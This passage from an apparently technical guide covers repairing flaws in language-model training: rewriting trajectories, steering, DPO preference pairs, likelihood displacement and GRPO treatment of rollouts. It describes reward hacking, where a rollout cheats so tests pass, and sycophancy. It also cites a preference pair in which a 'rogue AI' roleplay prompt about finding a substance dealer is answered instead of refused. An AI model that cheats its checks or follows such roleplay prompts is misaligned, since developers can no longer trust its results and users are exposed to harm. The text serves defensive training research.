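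The rewriter's probabilities may also be unknown, for example when a person wrote the text. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) sets the denominator to 1, so each token's weight is the model's own probability for it. The push becomes $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 for both tokens in the earlier example. This stops unlikely tokens from dominating, but it also gives almost no push to corrections the model would almost never write, which is a drawback when the aim is to repair a flaw.

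### Using the model's own solutions where possible

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, reduce the mismatch before training starts. They begin with a set of mathematics problems and expert solutions, and replace as many of the solutions as they can:

1. The model attempts each problem ten times. If any attempt is correct, a randomly chosen correct one replaces the expert solution.
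2. If all ten fail, a prompt shows the model the expert solution and asks it to solve the problem again in its own way. The model makes ten more attempts, and a correct one again replaces the expert text.
3. If those fail too, the expert solution stays in the training set.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about 60% of the 48,000 training solutions came from unaided attempts, 24% from guided attempts and 16% from the expert text. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the shares were 56%, 34% and 10%. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

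| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 15.4% |
| SFT on expert solutions | 23.2% | 11.4% |
| SFT on the rewritten set | 30.3% | 19.1% |
| DFT on expert solutions | 36.6% | 22.5% |
| DFT on the rewritten set | 42.0% | 24.1% |

Llama performed worse after SFT on correct expert solutions than before training, but it improved when the solutions were rewritten first. DFT, which changes the loss weights and leaves the text unchanged, helped both models more than rewriting did. Adding rewriting to DFT improved Llama by only another 1.5 points.

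The guided attempts most closely resemble repairing a failed trajectory. With DFT on the Qwen model, using only the guided replacements gave 38.4%, compared with 38.8% for only the unaided ones, even though there were fewer than half as many guided solutions.

They also still had low probability under the model. Replacing the expert text raised the average log-probability of a solution from −184 to −83 on problems the model could solve unaided, but only from −281 to −259 on problems that needed guidance. These figures are totals for whole solutions, so shorter solutions could explain part of either increase.

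### Training a rewriter with RL

The benchmarks in *Mind the Gap* all test mathematics, so they don't show whether rewriting protects other abilities. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, measured this and proposed a different kind of rewriter.

Rewriting with a fixed prompt has two possible weaknesses. The model writes its solution with the expert's solution in context, but is trained to produce it from the question alone. Text that is natural in the first context may be unnatural in the second. A fixed template may also make the rewrites too similar, so the training data covers only a few of the many good ways to answer.

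Their rewriter is a copy of the original model with a small LoRA adapter, which they train with RL. For each problem it writes ten versions, and the reward has three parts:

- **Correctness.** A program checks the final answer and a judge model checks the reasoning. A version that fails either check gets no reward at all.
- **Familiarity.** A version earns more if the original model, seeing only the question, gives it a higher average log-probability per token than the other passing versions.
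- **Variety.** A version earns more if its meaning differs from the other passing versions.

The developers then run the trained rewriter on 50,000 other problems, keep the expert solution wherever the rewrite fails the correctness check, and fine-tune the original model on the resulting solutions. In the table, "general" is the average score on broad knowledge and reasoning tests, excluding their mathematics parts.

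| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B: mathematics | Llama 3.2 3B: general | Mistral 7B: mathematics | Mistral 7B: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 45.2 | 10.6 | 40.5 |
| Expert solutions | 21.8 | 37.3 | 16.4 | 32.8 |
| Rewrites from a fixed template | 19.8 | 40.3 | 13.8 | 35.4 |
| *Mind the Gap* method | 20.3 | 40.4 | 14.6 | 34.4 |
| Rewrites from the trained rewriter | 21.1 | 43.2 | 16.5 | 37.6 |

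Both fixed-prompt methods reduced forgetting but lost about 30% to 70% of the gain in mathematics. The trained rewriter kept most or all of that gain, with less forgetting.

For Llama 3.2 3B, removing the variety reward lowered the mathematics score from 21.1 to 20.2 and the general score from 43.1 to 40.9. Without the familiarity reward, the general score fell further, to 39.4. These results suggest that variety matters, but they don't measure how much variety a fixed template loses. A rewriter trained only for correctness passed the check most often (78%, compared with 75% for the full method) but produced the weakest student.

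Wang, Jian and colleagues also tested using expert text as a last resort. Dropping the roughly 12,500 problems on which the rewriter had failed lowered the mathematics score from 21.1 to 20.3 and raised the general score from 43.2 to 43.7. Keeping the expert solutions therefore seems worth the slightly lower general score if the developer mainly cares about the new skill.

These results cover only mathematics and models of at most 7 billion parameters. The method also needs an RL run and a reliable check, and a developer who has both could instead train the model directly with RL. The rewriter is probably most useful on problems that the model can't solve without seeing a solution.

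### Does on-policy text prevent forgetting?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give a more general reason to prefer familiar text. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and RL. When the two methods did similarly well on the new task, the RL models scored nearly as well as before on unrelated benchmarks, while the SFT models' scores fell much more.

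They argue that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model from the original, $\pi_0$. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right].$$

This quantity accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image experiment. The paper's term "RL's Razor" refers to RL's tendency to find, among all the solutions to a new task, one close to the original model.

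In the image experiment, a network had to label each image of a digit with any digit of the same parity (even or odd), so many sets of labels were correct. SFT caused more forgetting than RL when it used an arbitrary correct set, but less when it used the correct set closest to the network's original answers. This suggests that SFT on rewritten text can cause little forgetting if the text is close enough to what the model would write.

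The same paper also tested whether RL forgets less because it uses negative examples. On the science questions, an RL method that learned only from the model's correct attempts behaved much like GRPO, and an offline method with negative examples behaved much like SFT. RL therefore seems to forget less because it learns from on-policy text.

Their theory also implies that rejection sampling from the model itself stays as close to the model as a method can while producing only passing answers. If the pass rate is $p$, filtering makes each passing answer $1/p$ times as likely, so the filtered text is $-\ln p$ nats from the model. That is 0.7 nats at a pass rate of 50% and 3.9 nats at 2%, both much less than the 20 nats in the rewriter example.

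However, training on text close to what the model would write doesn't guarantee that the model stays close to its original behavior. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT on a larger model's correct answers, SFT on correct answers the model itself wrote before training, and GRPO. The table shows the average number of points Llama 3.2 1B lost on other tasks.

| Training method | After instruction following | After general knowledge | After arithmetic |
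|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a 70-billion-parameter model's answers | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| SFT on the original model's own answers | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| GRPO | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

The model's own answers helped a lot with instruction following but not with the other two tasks. This is probably because the answers become off-policy as soon as the model starts to change, while training keeps pushing it toward the same fixed texts. When Chen, Razin and colleagues had Qwen models write new answers at the start of every epoch (one pass through the training data), SFT reached at least comparable accuracy with little or no forgetting. Developers who train on rewritten text for several epochs should therefore consider regenerating it between epochs.

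The same paper weakens the claim that KL divergence determines forgetting, since the correlation between them was only 0.52 across its models, methods and tasks. When Llama 3.2 1B was trained on general knowledge, using its own answers led to a smaller KL divergence than using the larger model's (39 nats against 48), but more forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also finds that KL doesn't fully predict forgetting. In its experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model kept more of its internal circuits with RL than with SFT, but learned the new task more slowly.

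Some of the forgetting attributed to off-policy text may instead come from high learning rates. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that SFT causes far less forgetting than people think, and finds that larger learning rates cause substantial losses of earlier abilities in Llama 3.1 8B. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) cites earlier evidence that low rates partly prevent forgetting.

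The learning rate probably isn't the whole explanation. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal still found a gap after trying many settings. In *Retaining by Doing*, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but left SFT short of the target accuracy, even with more epochs. However, lowering it is much easier than building a rewriting system, so a developer should try that first.

Mixing ordinary data from earlier training into the new set is another easy way to protect against forgetting. In the simple mathematical model of *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), if a fifth of the SFT data shows the old behavior, the trained model gives that behavior a fifth of its probability. Real models are more complicated, but the result suggests that even a modest share of old data can prevent complete forgetting.

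### Steering the model toward a clean answer

A developer can also get a clean answer from the model without a rewriter or a corrective prompt, by steering it. Steering changes the model's internal activations while it writes:

$$h' = h - \alpha v.$$

Here $h$ is the activation at some layer, $v$ is a direction associated with the unwanted trait, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Developers often estimate $v$ by taking the average activation on answers that show the trait and subtracting the average on answers that don't. They then train the unsteered model on the steered answers. Steering uses no corrective prompt, so prompt wording can't end up in the training text as it did in *Teaching Claude Why*. But strong steering can produce strange text, so steered answers need the same checks as rewrites.

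The main evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 Anthropic project in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that fix flaws in small open models. One flaw was sycophancy, which they define as caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. Of the methods the agents proposed for it, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. According to Anthropic, the agents used steering to produce cleaner training examples than the usual prompting does.

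Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the original Qwen3.5-2B and a perfect score it closed. In the run with no restrictions on method, the best method closed 26.4% of the gap by training the model to match a steered copy of itself. In that run, 74% of the methods used steering.

Three further runs tested which training methods and data mattered. When the agents could use only SFT, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap with data they designed themselves, including the model's own answers, and 6.0% with unaltered public data. Allowing self-distillation raised this to 18.7%. In self-distillation, the model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens, and the teacher is a version of the same model.

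How the model learned from clean answers mattered more than where the answers came from. The restricted runs excluded steering, so they don't show how well the version most like rewriting, plain SFT on steered answers, would work. Each restriction also had only one run, and the scores come from the same benchmarks the agents were trying to improve on.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar teacher without steering. The same model acts as the teacher when its prompt includes an expert demonstration and as the student when it doesn't, and the student learns on-policy. This gave higher accuracy on new tasks than SFT, with substantially less forgetting. A developer could use a corrected trajectory as the demonstration, so the student learns from it without copying its exact wording.

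Training a model on its own text can still have side effects. In the Anthropic project, the best method for each of the ten flaws lowered scores on an instruction-following test, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities, but their tests were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

### Checking the rewrites

**Token probabilities.** The developer can compute the probability that the model to be trained assigns to each text before and after rewriting, given the exact prompt from the training example. Averages per token are more useful than totals, because a shorter text has a higher total. A good repair will often have a few unlikely tokens at the correction and likely ones elsewhere. If most tokens have become less likely, the rewriter has probably changed the style. But a high probability isn't evidence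 of quality, since a model that tends to flatter will assign a high probability to its own flattery.

The developer should compare the rewrites with the originals and with new samples from the model, checking their length and how often common openings and phrases appear in each. If "That's an easy one to miss" opens 6% of the rewrites but only 0.1% of the new samples, the model will probably pick up the phrase, even though each rewrite looks fine by itself.

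Counting phrases won't reveal whether a model has picked up a general tendency from the rewriter, such as reassuring users who are wrong. To check, the developer can train one trial student on the rewrites and another on the model's own sound answers, then put the same questions to both students and the rewriter. If only the student trained on the rewrites shares a habit with the rewriter, the habit probably came from the rewriter.

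As a control, the developer can also rewrite flawless responses in the same way, then train one student on the originals and another on the rewrites. Because there were no flaws to fix, any loss of ability or new habit in the second student must come from the rewriting or from chance, which repeated runs can help rule out.

It can also be useful to include rewrites of sound responses in the final training set. If most of the flawed responses come from conversations in which the user made a mistake, and the developer rewrites only the flawed responses, the student may learn to switch to the rewriter's style whenever a user is wrong. In the Anthropic project, the best method for deception addressed a similar problem by pairing prompts containing a false statement with otherwise identical prompts containing a true one, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting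 everything. More than half of the agents' methods used matched pairs of this kind.

These comparisons need enough test questions to detect a meaningful difference. With 200 questions and a score near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about 7 points in each direction, so a 5-point loss could easily go unnoticed. With 2,000 questions, the interval narrows to about 2 points in each direction.

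## Using flawed trajectories as rejected examples in preference learning

A rewrite normally replaces the flawed response in the training set, but preference learning keeps both. The rewrite, or another good response, becomes the chosen response $y^+$, the flawed one becomes the rejected response $y^-$, and the model learns from the contrast. The best-known method is DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning.

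### The DPO loss

DPO starts from an RL problem. A model should earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ for its response $y$ to prompt $x$, but pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model it started as. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the best possible model for this problem:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right).$$

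The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the two responses answer the same prompt, so DPO needs no separate reward model. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}.$$

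Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability. The gap $\Delta$ measures how much training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. For an agent run, the log-probabilities should cover only the text the model wrote, not the tool results.

For one pair, a training step changes the parameters in proportion to

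$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big].$$

In the weight formula from the first section, the chosen response gets a positive weight and the rejected response gets an equally large negative weight. Both weights shrink as the gap $\Delta$ grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.27 at a gap of 10 nats and 0.007 at 50 nats. DPO therefore penalizes a rejected response less once the gap is wide, which a plain negative weight does not do.

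However, the loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities. Suppose that during training the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 2 nats and that of the rejected one falls by 12. The gap is then $-2-(-12) = 10$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss drops from $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$ to $-\log\sigma(1) = 0.313$, even though the model is now only about 14% as likely as before to write the chosen response. The loss would be the same if the chosen response had risen by 2 nats and the rejected one had fallen by 8. A developer should therefore track the two log-probabilities separately.

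### Why the chosen response can become less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the loss improves but the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls. Since probabilities sum to one, other responses must become more likely. This is benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

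Both kinds appeared when they trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. After Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

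The explanation lies in how a model scores words. Each word $z$ has a vector $W_z$, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. Training on a one-word pair pushes the state along $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, so every word's score changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle.$$

In a made-up example, the first number in each vector measures agreement and the second measures mildness. "Never" is $(-3, 0)$, "No" is $(-2, 1)$ and "Yes" is $(2, 1)$. Moving in the direction from "Never" to "No", which is $(1, 1)$, changes the scores of "Never", "No" and "Yes" by −3, −1 and +3 respectively. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but the score of "Yes" rises the most. This happens because the disagreement that "No" and "Never" share cancels in the subtraction, leaving a push toward being less negative.

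The same thing happened with whole responses to unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses per request from Gemma-2B-IT and from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If only one of the two was a refusal, they labeled it as preferred, and if both were of the same type, a reward model picked the better one. The models already refused most of the time, so both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, even though no pair preferred an answer to a refusal. Refusal rates on new requests dropped similarly.

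### Preventing the displacement

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Write $H^+$ for the sum of the model's internal state vectors across the chosen response, and $H^-$ for the same sum across the rejected one. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2.$$

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. On UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, the chosen response's probability always fell more in groups of pairs with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this drop.

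On the refusal data, three remedies prevented the drop in refusals. The first added an SFT term, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response. The second kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, and it raised refusal rates more than the first. The third trained on human-labeled responses from a varied set of other models.

Filtering by score meant discarding at least 85% of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Pairs of two refusals or two answers tended to score high, and training on either type alone lowered refusal rates. If a judge can detect the flaw, a developer can therefore get much of the benefit more simply, by keeping only pairs in which exactly one response has it.

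Razin and colleagues also note that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement is probably benign in many ordinary datasets. It matters most when the responses that become more likely could be harmful.

### When another flawed reply takes over

Even a well-chosen pair includes only one flawed response, and the model may produce others. Suppose a user has made a mistake and the model gives one of three replies: a sneering reply with probability 0.6, a differently worded sneer with probability 0.3, or a respectful reply with probability 0.1.

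| | First sneer | Second sneer | Respectful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| First sneer removed, the rest rescaled | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| First sneer pushed down to 0.01 by a negative weight alone | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| First sneer pushed down to 0.01 by DPO, with the respectful reply chosen | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.88 |

If the first sneer disappears and the other responses keep their proportions, the probability of the second sneer rises to 0.75, so the model still sneers most of the time.

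Gradient descent with only a negative weight does worse. Each step raises the scores of the other replies in proportion to their current probabilities, so the second sneer initially gains three times as much as the respectful reply. By the time the first sneer has fallen to 1%, the respectful reply is less likely than it was at the start. (The next section covers penalties in RL, where fresh sampling changes this picture.)

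With DPO, the same calculation gives a much better result, because the positive weight directs probability toward the preferred reply. But the calculation assumes each reply's score can move independently. In a real model the replies share internal representations, which is how displacement arises. Training might lower the second sneer's score along with the first's because the two are alike, or lower the respectful reply's score because it shares most of its wording with both.

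It therefore makes sense to sample several flawed replies per prompt and use each as a rejected response. After training, the developer can sample from the new model on the same prompts. If a different sneer has become common, the developer can use replies containing it as rejected responses in the next round.

### What the model learns from a pair

DPO's training data shows which response is better but not why, so a model can lower the loss by learning any feature that reliably separates chosen responses from rejected ones, whether or not the developer meant to teach it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) describes the reward implied by a preference dataset as a sum of separate terms for concepts such as helpfulness, honesty or heavy formatting. If the chosen responses use more bold text than the rejected ones, the term for bold text is positive.

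In the example from the section on rewriting, an agent asks "Did you even read the documentation?" before fixing a script. Developers can build two kinds of preference pair from this debugging run.

To make a minimal pair, the developer deletes or rewords the sneer and changes nothing else. Everything before the sneer is identical in both versions, so its log-probabilities cancel exactly in $\Delta$. The text after the sneer is also identical, but its context differs, so its log-probabilities cancel only approximately. Nearly all of the update therefore concerns the sneer.

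For an independent pair, the developer samples two complete runs and takes the polite one as chosen. The two runs may also differ in length, which files they open and how they fix the bug. Differences that are uncorrelated with politeness tend to average out over many pairs, but correlated ones don't. If the polite run is longer in 7,000 of 10,000 pairs, training pushes toward length in those pairs and against it in only 3,000. To catch this, the developer can check whether length alone identifies the chosen run in well over half of the pairs.

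If another model writes every correction in a set of minimal pairs and the student writes every flawed original, authorship predicts the label perfectly, and the student can lower the loss by imitating the corrector's style. Bhalla and colleagues avoided this problem when they built pairs to teach traits on purpose. They had GPT-4.1-mini write both responses from the same template, with a description of the trait included for only one response. Using this method to remove a flaw, however, would make the rejected response another model's imitation of the flaw, which the student might never write. The student can instead write both responses, with a corrective prompt for the chosen one.

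Similar wording did not predict displacement in Razin and colleagues' tests, but this may not hold for minimal pairs, since ordinary preference datasets probably contain few of them. They also found that the rejected response was often longer in high-scoring pairs. Deleting a sneer to create the chosen response also leaves the rejected one longer, so replacing the sneer with something considerate of about the same length may be safer.

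Minimal pairs seem better for a flaw in one identifiable place, such as a sneer or an invented fact. Independent samples make more sense when the flaw affects the whole response, because a small edit can't fix it. In that case, the developer should match the chosen and rejected responses on length, author and success at the task.

### Learning from wrong solutions

The strongest early evidence for using failures as rejected examples comes from mathematics. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems with solutions, then fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama 2 7B on them. Adding correct solutions written by the fine-tuned models themselves helped about as much as doubling the number of synthetic problems.

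Accuracy eventually leveled off or fell as this form of rejection sampling added many more correct solutions to the same problems. The method checked only final answers, so some of the solutions it kept contained wrong or irrelevant steps. To test whether such steps were to blame, Setlur and colleagues inserted more of them into solutions that still reached the correct answer. Fine-tuning on these solutions made the model worse than it had been before.

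Wrong solutions helped to correct this, but only when they were carefully paired with correct ones. Pairing any correct solution with any incorrect one gave no improvement over SFT, even after $\beta$ was tuned. A wrong solution might contain nine good steps and one bad one, and ordinary DPO penalizes all ten.

Their better method looks for the step that did the damage. Let $Q_i$ be the chance of reaching the right answer when a model continues from step $i$. The advantage of step $i$ is

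$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}.$$

If the chance of success is 80% after step 3 and 10% after step 4, step 4 has an advantage of −0.7. In practice they used a simpler version:

1. The fine-tuned model writes eight wrong solutions to each problem.
2. From each step of a wrong solution, the model writes several continuations, which give an estimate of $Q_i$.
3. The method finds the step with the lowest chance of success (the earliest one if there is a tie) and cuts the solution off there.
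4. The shortened solution becomes the rejected response, and a complete correct solution becomes the chosen one.

Training on these pairs matched the effect of eight times as many synthetic problems, but the error rate falls slowly as problems are added. In the paper's SFT runs, it fell roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and as $D^{-0.05}$ on the harder MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems. Eight times the data would therefore cut errors by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The method also saves problems rather than computation, because estimating $Q_i$ takes many continuations per solution.

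They also prove that DPO can have the same optimum as a form of RL that weights each step by its advantage. The proof requires pairs that share all their steps up to some point and then differ in the next one, a formal version of a minimal pair. The practical method doesn't meet this condition because its chosen solution is a separate text. Cutting the rejected solution short may also help by making it shorter than the chosen one, which would reduce displacement.

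For agent runs, the same approach would require restarting a failed run from several points, as Lan and colleagues did in WebShop.

### How good the chosen response has to be

Flaws in the chosen response matter less in DPO than in SFT. A flaw that both responses share mostly cancels in $\Delta$, so a mediocre response can serve as the chosen one if the rejected response is worse. Delta learning relies on this by pairing responses that clearly differ in quality, even if the chosen one isn't excellent. Bhalla and colleagues note that part of the preference set in Dolci, the public dataset behind the OLMo 3 models, was built with delta-learning heuristics.

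A partial repair of a flawed trajectory may be good enough when the original serves as the rejected example. If the rewrite removes a sneer but keeps a clumsy explanation from the original, the model still learns mainly from the difference in tone.

When both responses in a pair share a serious flaw, the cancellation can hide it. Razin and colleagues had pairs of two harmful answers, and training the model to prefer the better one made it refuse less. A rule for picking the better response can also favor the wrong one. If a developer always prefers the stronger model's response, and the stronger model complies with a dangerous request that the weaker one refuses, training on that pair teaches the model to comply.

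### Preference pairs and character

Preference pairs suit character training because traits are easier to show by contrast than to define. A developer can sample one response with a written description of the character in the prompt and another without it, then label the first as chosen and the second as rejected. The developer leaves the description out of the training pair, as with the corrective prompts described earlier.

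In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open implementation of character training, which AI companies had long practiced without much academic study. They combined Constitutional AI with synthetic data in which the model reflects on itself, and gave three open models 11 different personas. They report that this shaped the models' character more effectively than system prompts or steering. The personas included a deeply caring one and a malevolent one, so the method works just as well for harmful traits, and the choice of preferred responses determines which kind the model learns.

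Bhalla and colleagues show that a model can learn a trait from a small share of its preference pairs. They replaced about 5% of Dolci's pairs (13,680) with ones whose chosen response showed a trait, such as overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins, and rewrote about 5% of the earlier SFT responses to match. Llama 3.1 8B trained on the goblin data mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to ordinary benchmark questions. The SFT step was necessary because DPO mostly amplifies what a model already does some of the time, and without that step they would have had to train so aggressively that general ability suffered.

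Removing a trait is harder when the two responses in each preference pair don't differ in it. Llama 3.1 8B was already sycophantic after SFT, and DPO on Dolci barely changed this. Bhalla and colleagues found little clear sycophancy in the data outside one narrow group of pairs. When they adjusted the loss to discourage sycophancy, the model stayed near its SFT level, and stronger adjustments only reduced its accuracy. To train sycophancy out of a model, a developer needs pairs in which only one response is sycophantic.

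### Harmful compliance from public preference data

The same paper is also the best available warning about trusting the labels. Dolci's preference set contains about 260,000 pairs from developers who were trying to build a good assistant. Bhalla and colleagues tried to predict, before any training, what a model would learn from these pairs.

One study passed both responses in every pair through the SFT model and used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal activity into features, which often match recognizable concepts. It then grouped related features and looked for groups that were more active in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. Predictions based on these differences accounted for 90% of the variation in how the features changed after DPO, and 58% for behaviors tied to particular kinds of prompt.

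One prediction was that the model would become more willing to answer dangerous requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary that also advertises the company's product, describes a typical pair. The prompt sets up a fictional world without ethics and asks the model, as a rogue AI, to find a dealer who can supply a certain substance. The chosen response complies, and the rejected one refuses.

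Bhalla and colleagues tested two repairs. To filter the data, they measured how strongly the SFT model's internal activity indicated refusal in each response, and removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response refused most strongly relative to the chosen one. The other repair, reward shaping, kept every pair but changed the loss to

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta + \lambda(s^+ - s^-)\big),$$

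where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the refusal scores of the chosen and rejected responses and $\lambda$ is negative. Suppose $\lambda = -2$. If the chosen response scores one unit lower on refusal, the initial factor in the update falls from 0.5 to 0.12, and if it scores one unit higher, the factor rises to 0.88. Reward shaping never reverses a label. It gives less weight to pairs that favor compliance and more to pairs that favor refusal.

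The table shows the share of harmful requests that led to a harmful response and, in brackets, the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | DPO after filtering | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% (89%) | 21.7% (99%) | 15.6% (96%) | 4.0% (84%) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% (90%) | 13.2% (98%) | 5.8% (93%) | 1.4% (80%) |
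| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% (90%) | 14.3% (100%) | 5.1% (98%) | 3.4% (96%) |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% (88%) | 19.7% (98%) | 5.0% (94%) | 0.3% (86%) |

Ordinary DPO made all four models answer more harmful requests. The 70-billion-parameter model was trained on a different public dataset, Tülu 3's, so the problem isn't limited to Dolci. DPO also made the models more accurate on benchmarks and more willing to answer harmless requests, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have missed the problem.

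Filtering seems the better choice for most purposes. It reduced harmful responses to the pre-DPO level or lower, while the models still answered more harmless requests than before DPO. Accuracy stayed within about one point of ordinary DPO. Reward shaping reduced harm much further, but three of the four models then refused more harmless requests than before DPO. These results come from the best settings for each repair, which Bhalla and colleagues chose from several candidates for the two smaller models, so a developer can expect somewhat weaker results from a first attempt.

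Razin and colleagues found a different failure. Their labels were right, but the pairs were too similar, so training moved probability to responses that nobody had labeled. In many Dolci pairs, the harmful response was labeled as preferred, and DPO trained the model to favor such responses. Checking the labels would catch the problem in Dolci but not the one Razin and colleagues found.

Narrower faults were harder to repair. After DPO on Dolci, Llama 3.1 8B invented more web links when users asked for help with sensitive topics, and it praised users who asked nonsensical questions about physics. It also readily wrote fan fiction in which fish die from a character's flatulence, because the chosen responses contained such scenes and the rejected ones were refusals. The best repair reduced each fault on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

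Correlated traits were part of the difficulty. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress a single formatting habit, such as bold text, most methods also changed the use of tables, emoji and dashes. A classifier trained to detect bold text often detected heavy formatting in general. A developer who removes pairs for flattery may also remove warmth.

Another part of the difficulty lay outside the preference data. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out the fan fiction pairs, but DPO still made the behavior somewhat more common. When they searched the SFT data for the OLMo models, they found a much larger group of similar stories. The model had probably learned to write them during SFT, and other preference pairs that rewarded compliance or creative writing could then bring them out. (A later section asks whether a model can also pick up a trait from the rejected responses themselves.)

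## Dropping or penalizing flawed rollouts in reinforcement learning

In RL the model keeps generating rollouts as it trains, so new flaws can appear at any step, unlike in a fixed preference dataset. When a detector flags a rollout, the developer can drop it from the update (also called screening in RL papers) or penalize it by lowering its reward.

### One cheat in a group of four

GRPO, the RL algorithm from the first section, weights each rollout by its advantage, which compares its reward $r_i$ with those of the other rollouts for the same prompt:

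$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation.

Suppose a group contains one correct solution, one cheat that passes the tests, and two honest attempts that fail.

| Treatment of the cheat | Correct solution | Cheat | Each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (rewards 1, 1, 0, 0) | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Drop it (rewards 1, 0, 0) | +1.41 | no weight | −0.71 |
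| Lower its reward to 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Lower its reward to −1 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |

If nothing is done about the cheating rollout, training reinforces it as strongly as the correct one. Dropping it prevents this but doesn't discourage cheating, and training still makes the rollouts that failed without cheating less likely. Giving the cheating rollout a reward of 0 penalizes it exactly as much as those failures. With a reward of −1, it is the only rollout that training makes less likely.

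The treatments differ more on a hard problem that no rollout solves honestly. With one cheat and three honest failures, the advantages without treatment are +1.73 for the cheat and −0.58 for each failure. If the developer drops the cheat, the other three rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Giving the cheat a reward of −1 reverses the signs, so training reinforces three wrong answers because they were honest. That is probably better than reinforcing the cheat, but training can then reinforce any response the detector doesn't flag, including one that doesn't attempt the problem.

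If all four rollouts cheat, neither dropping nor penalizing them helps. Dropping them leaves an empty group, and penalizing them equally leaves four equal rewards. A developer therefore has to start addressing a flaw while some rollouts are still free of it.

### Where a penalty moves the probability

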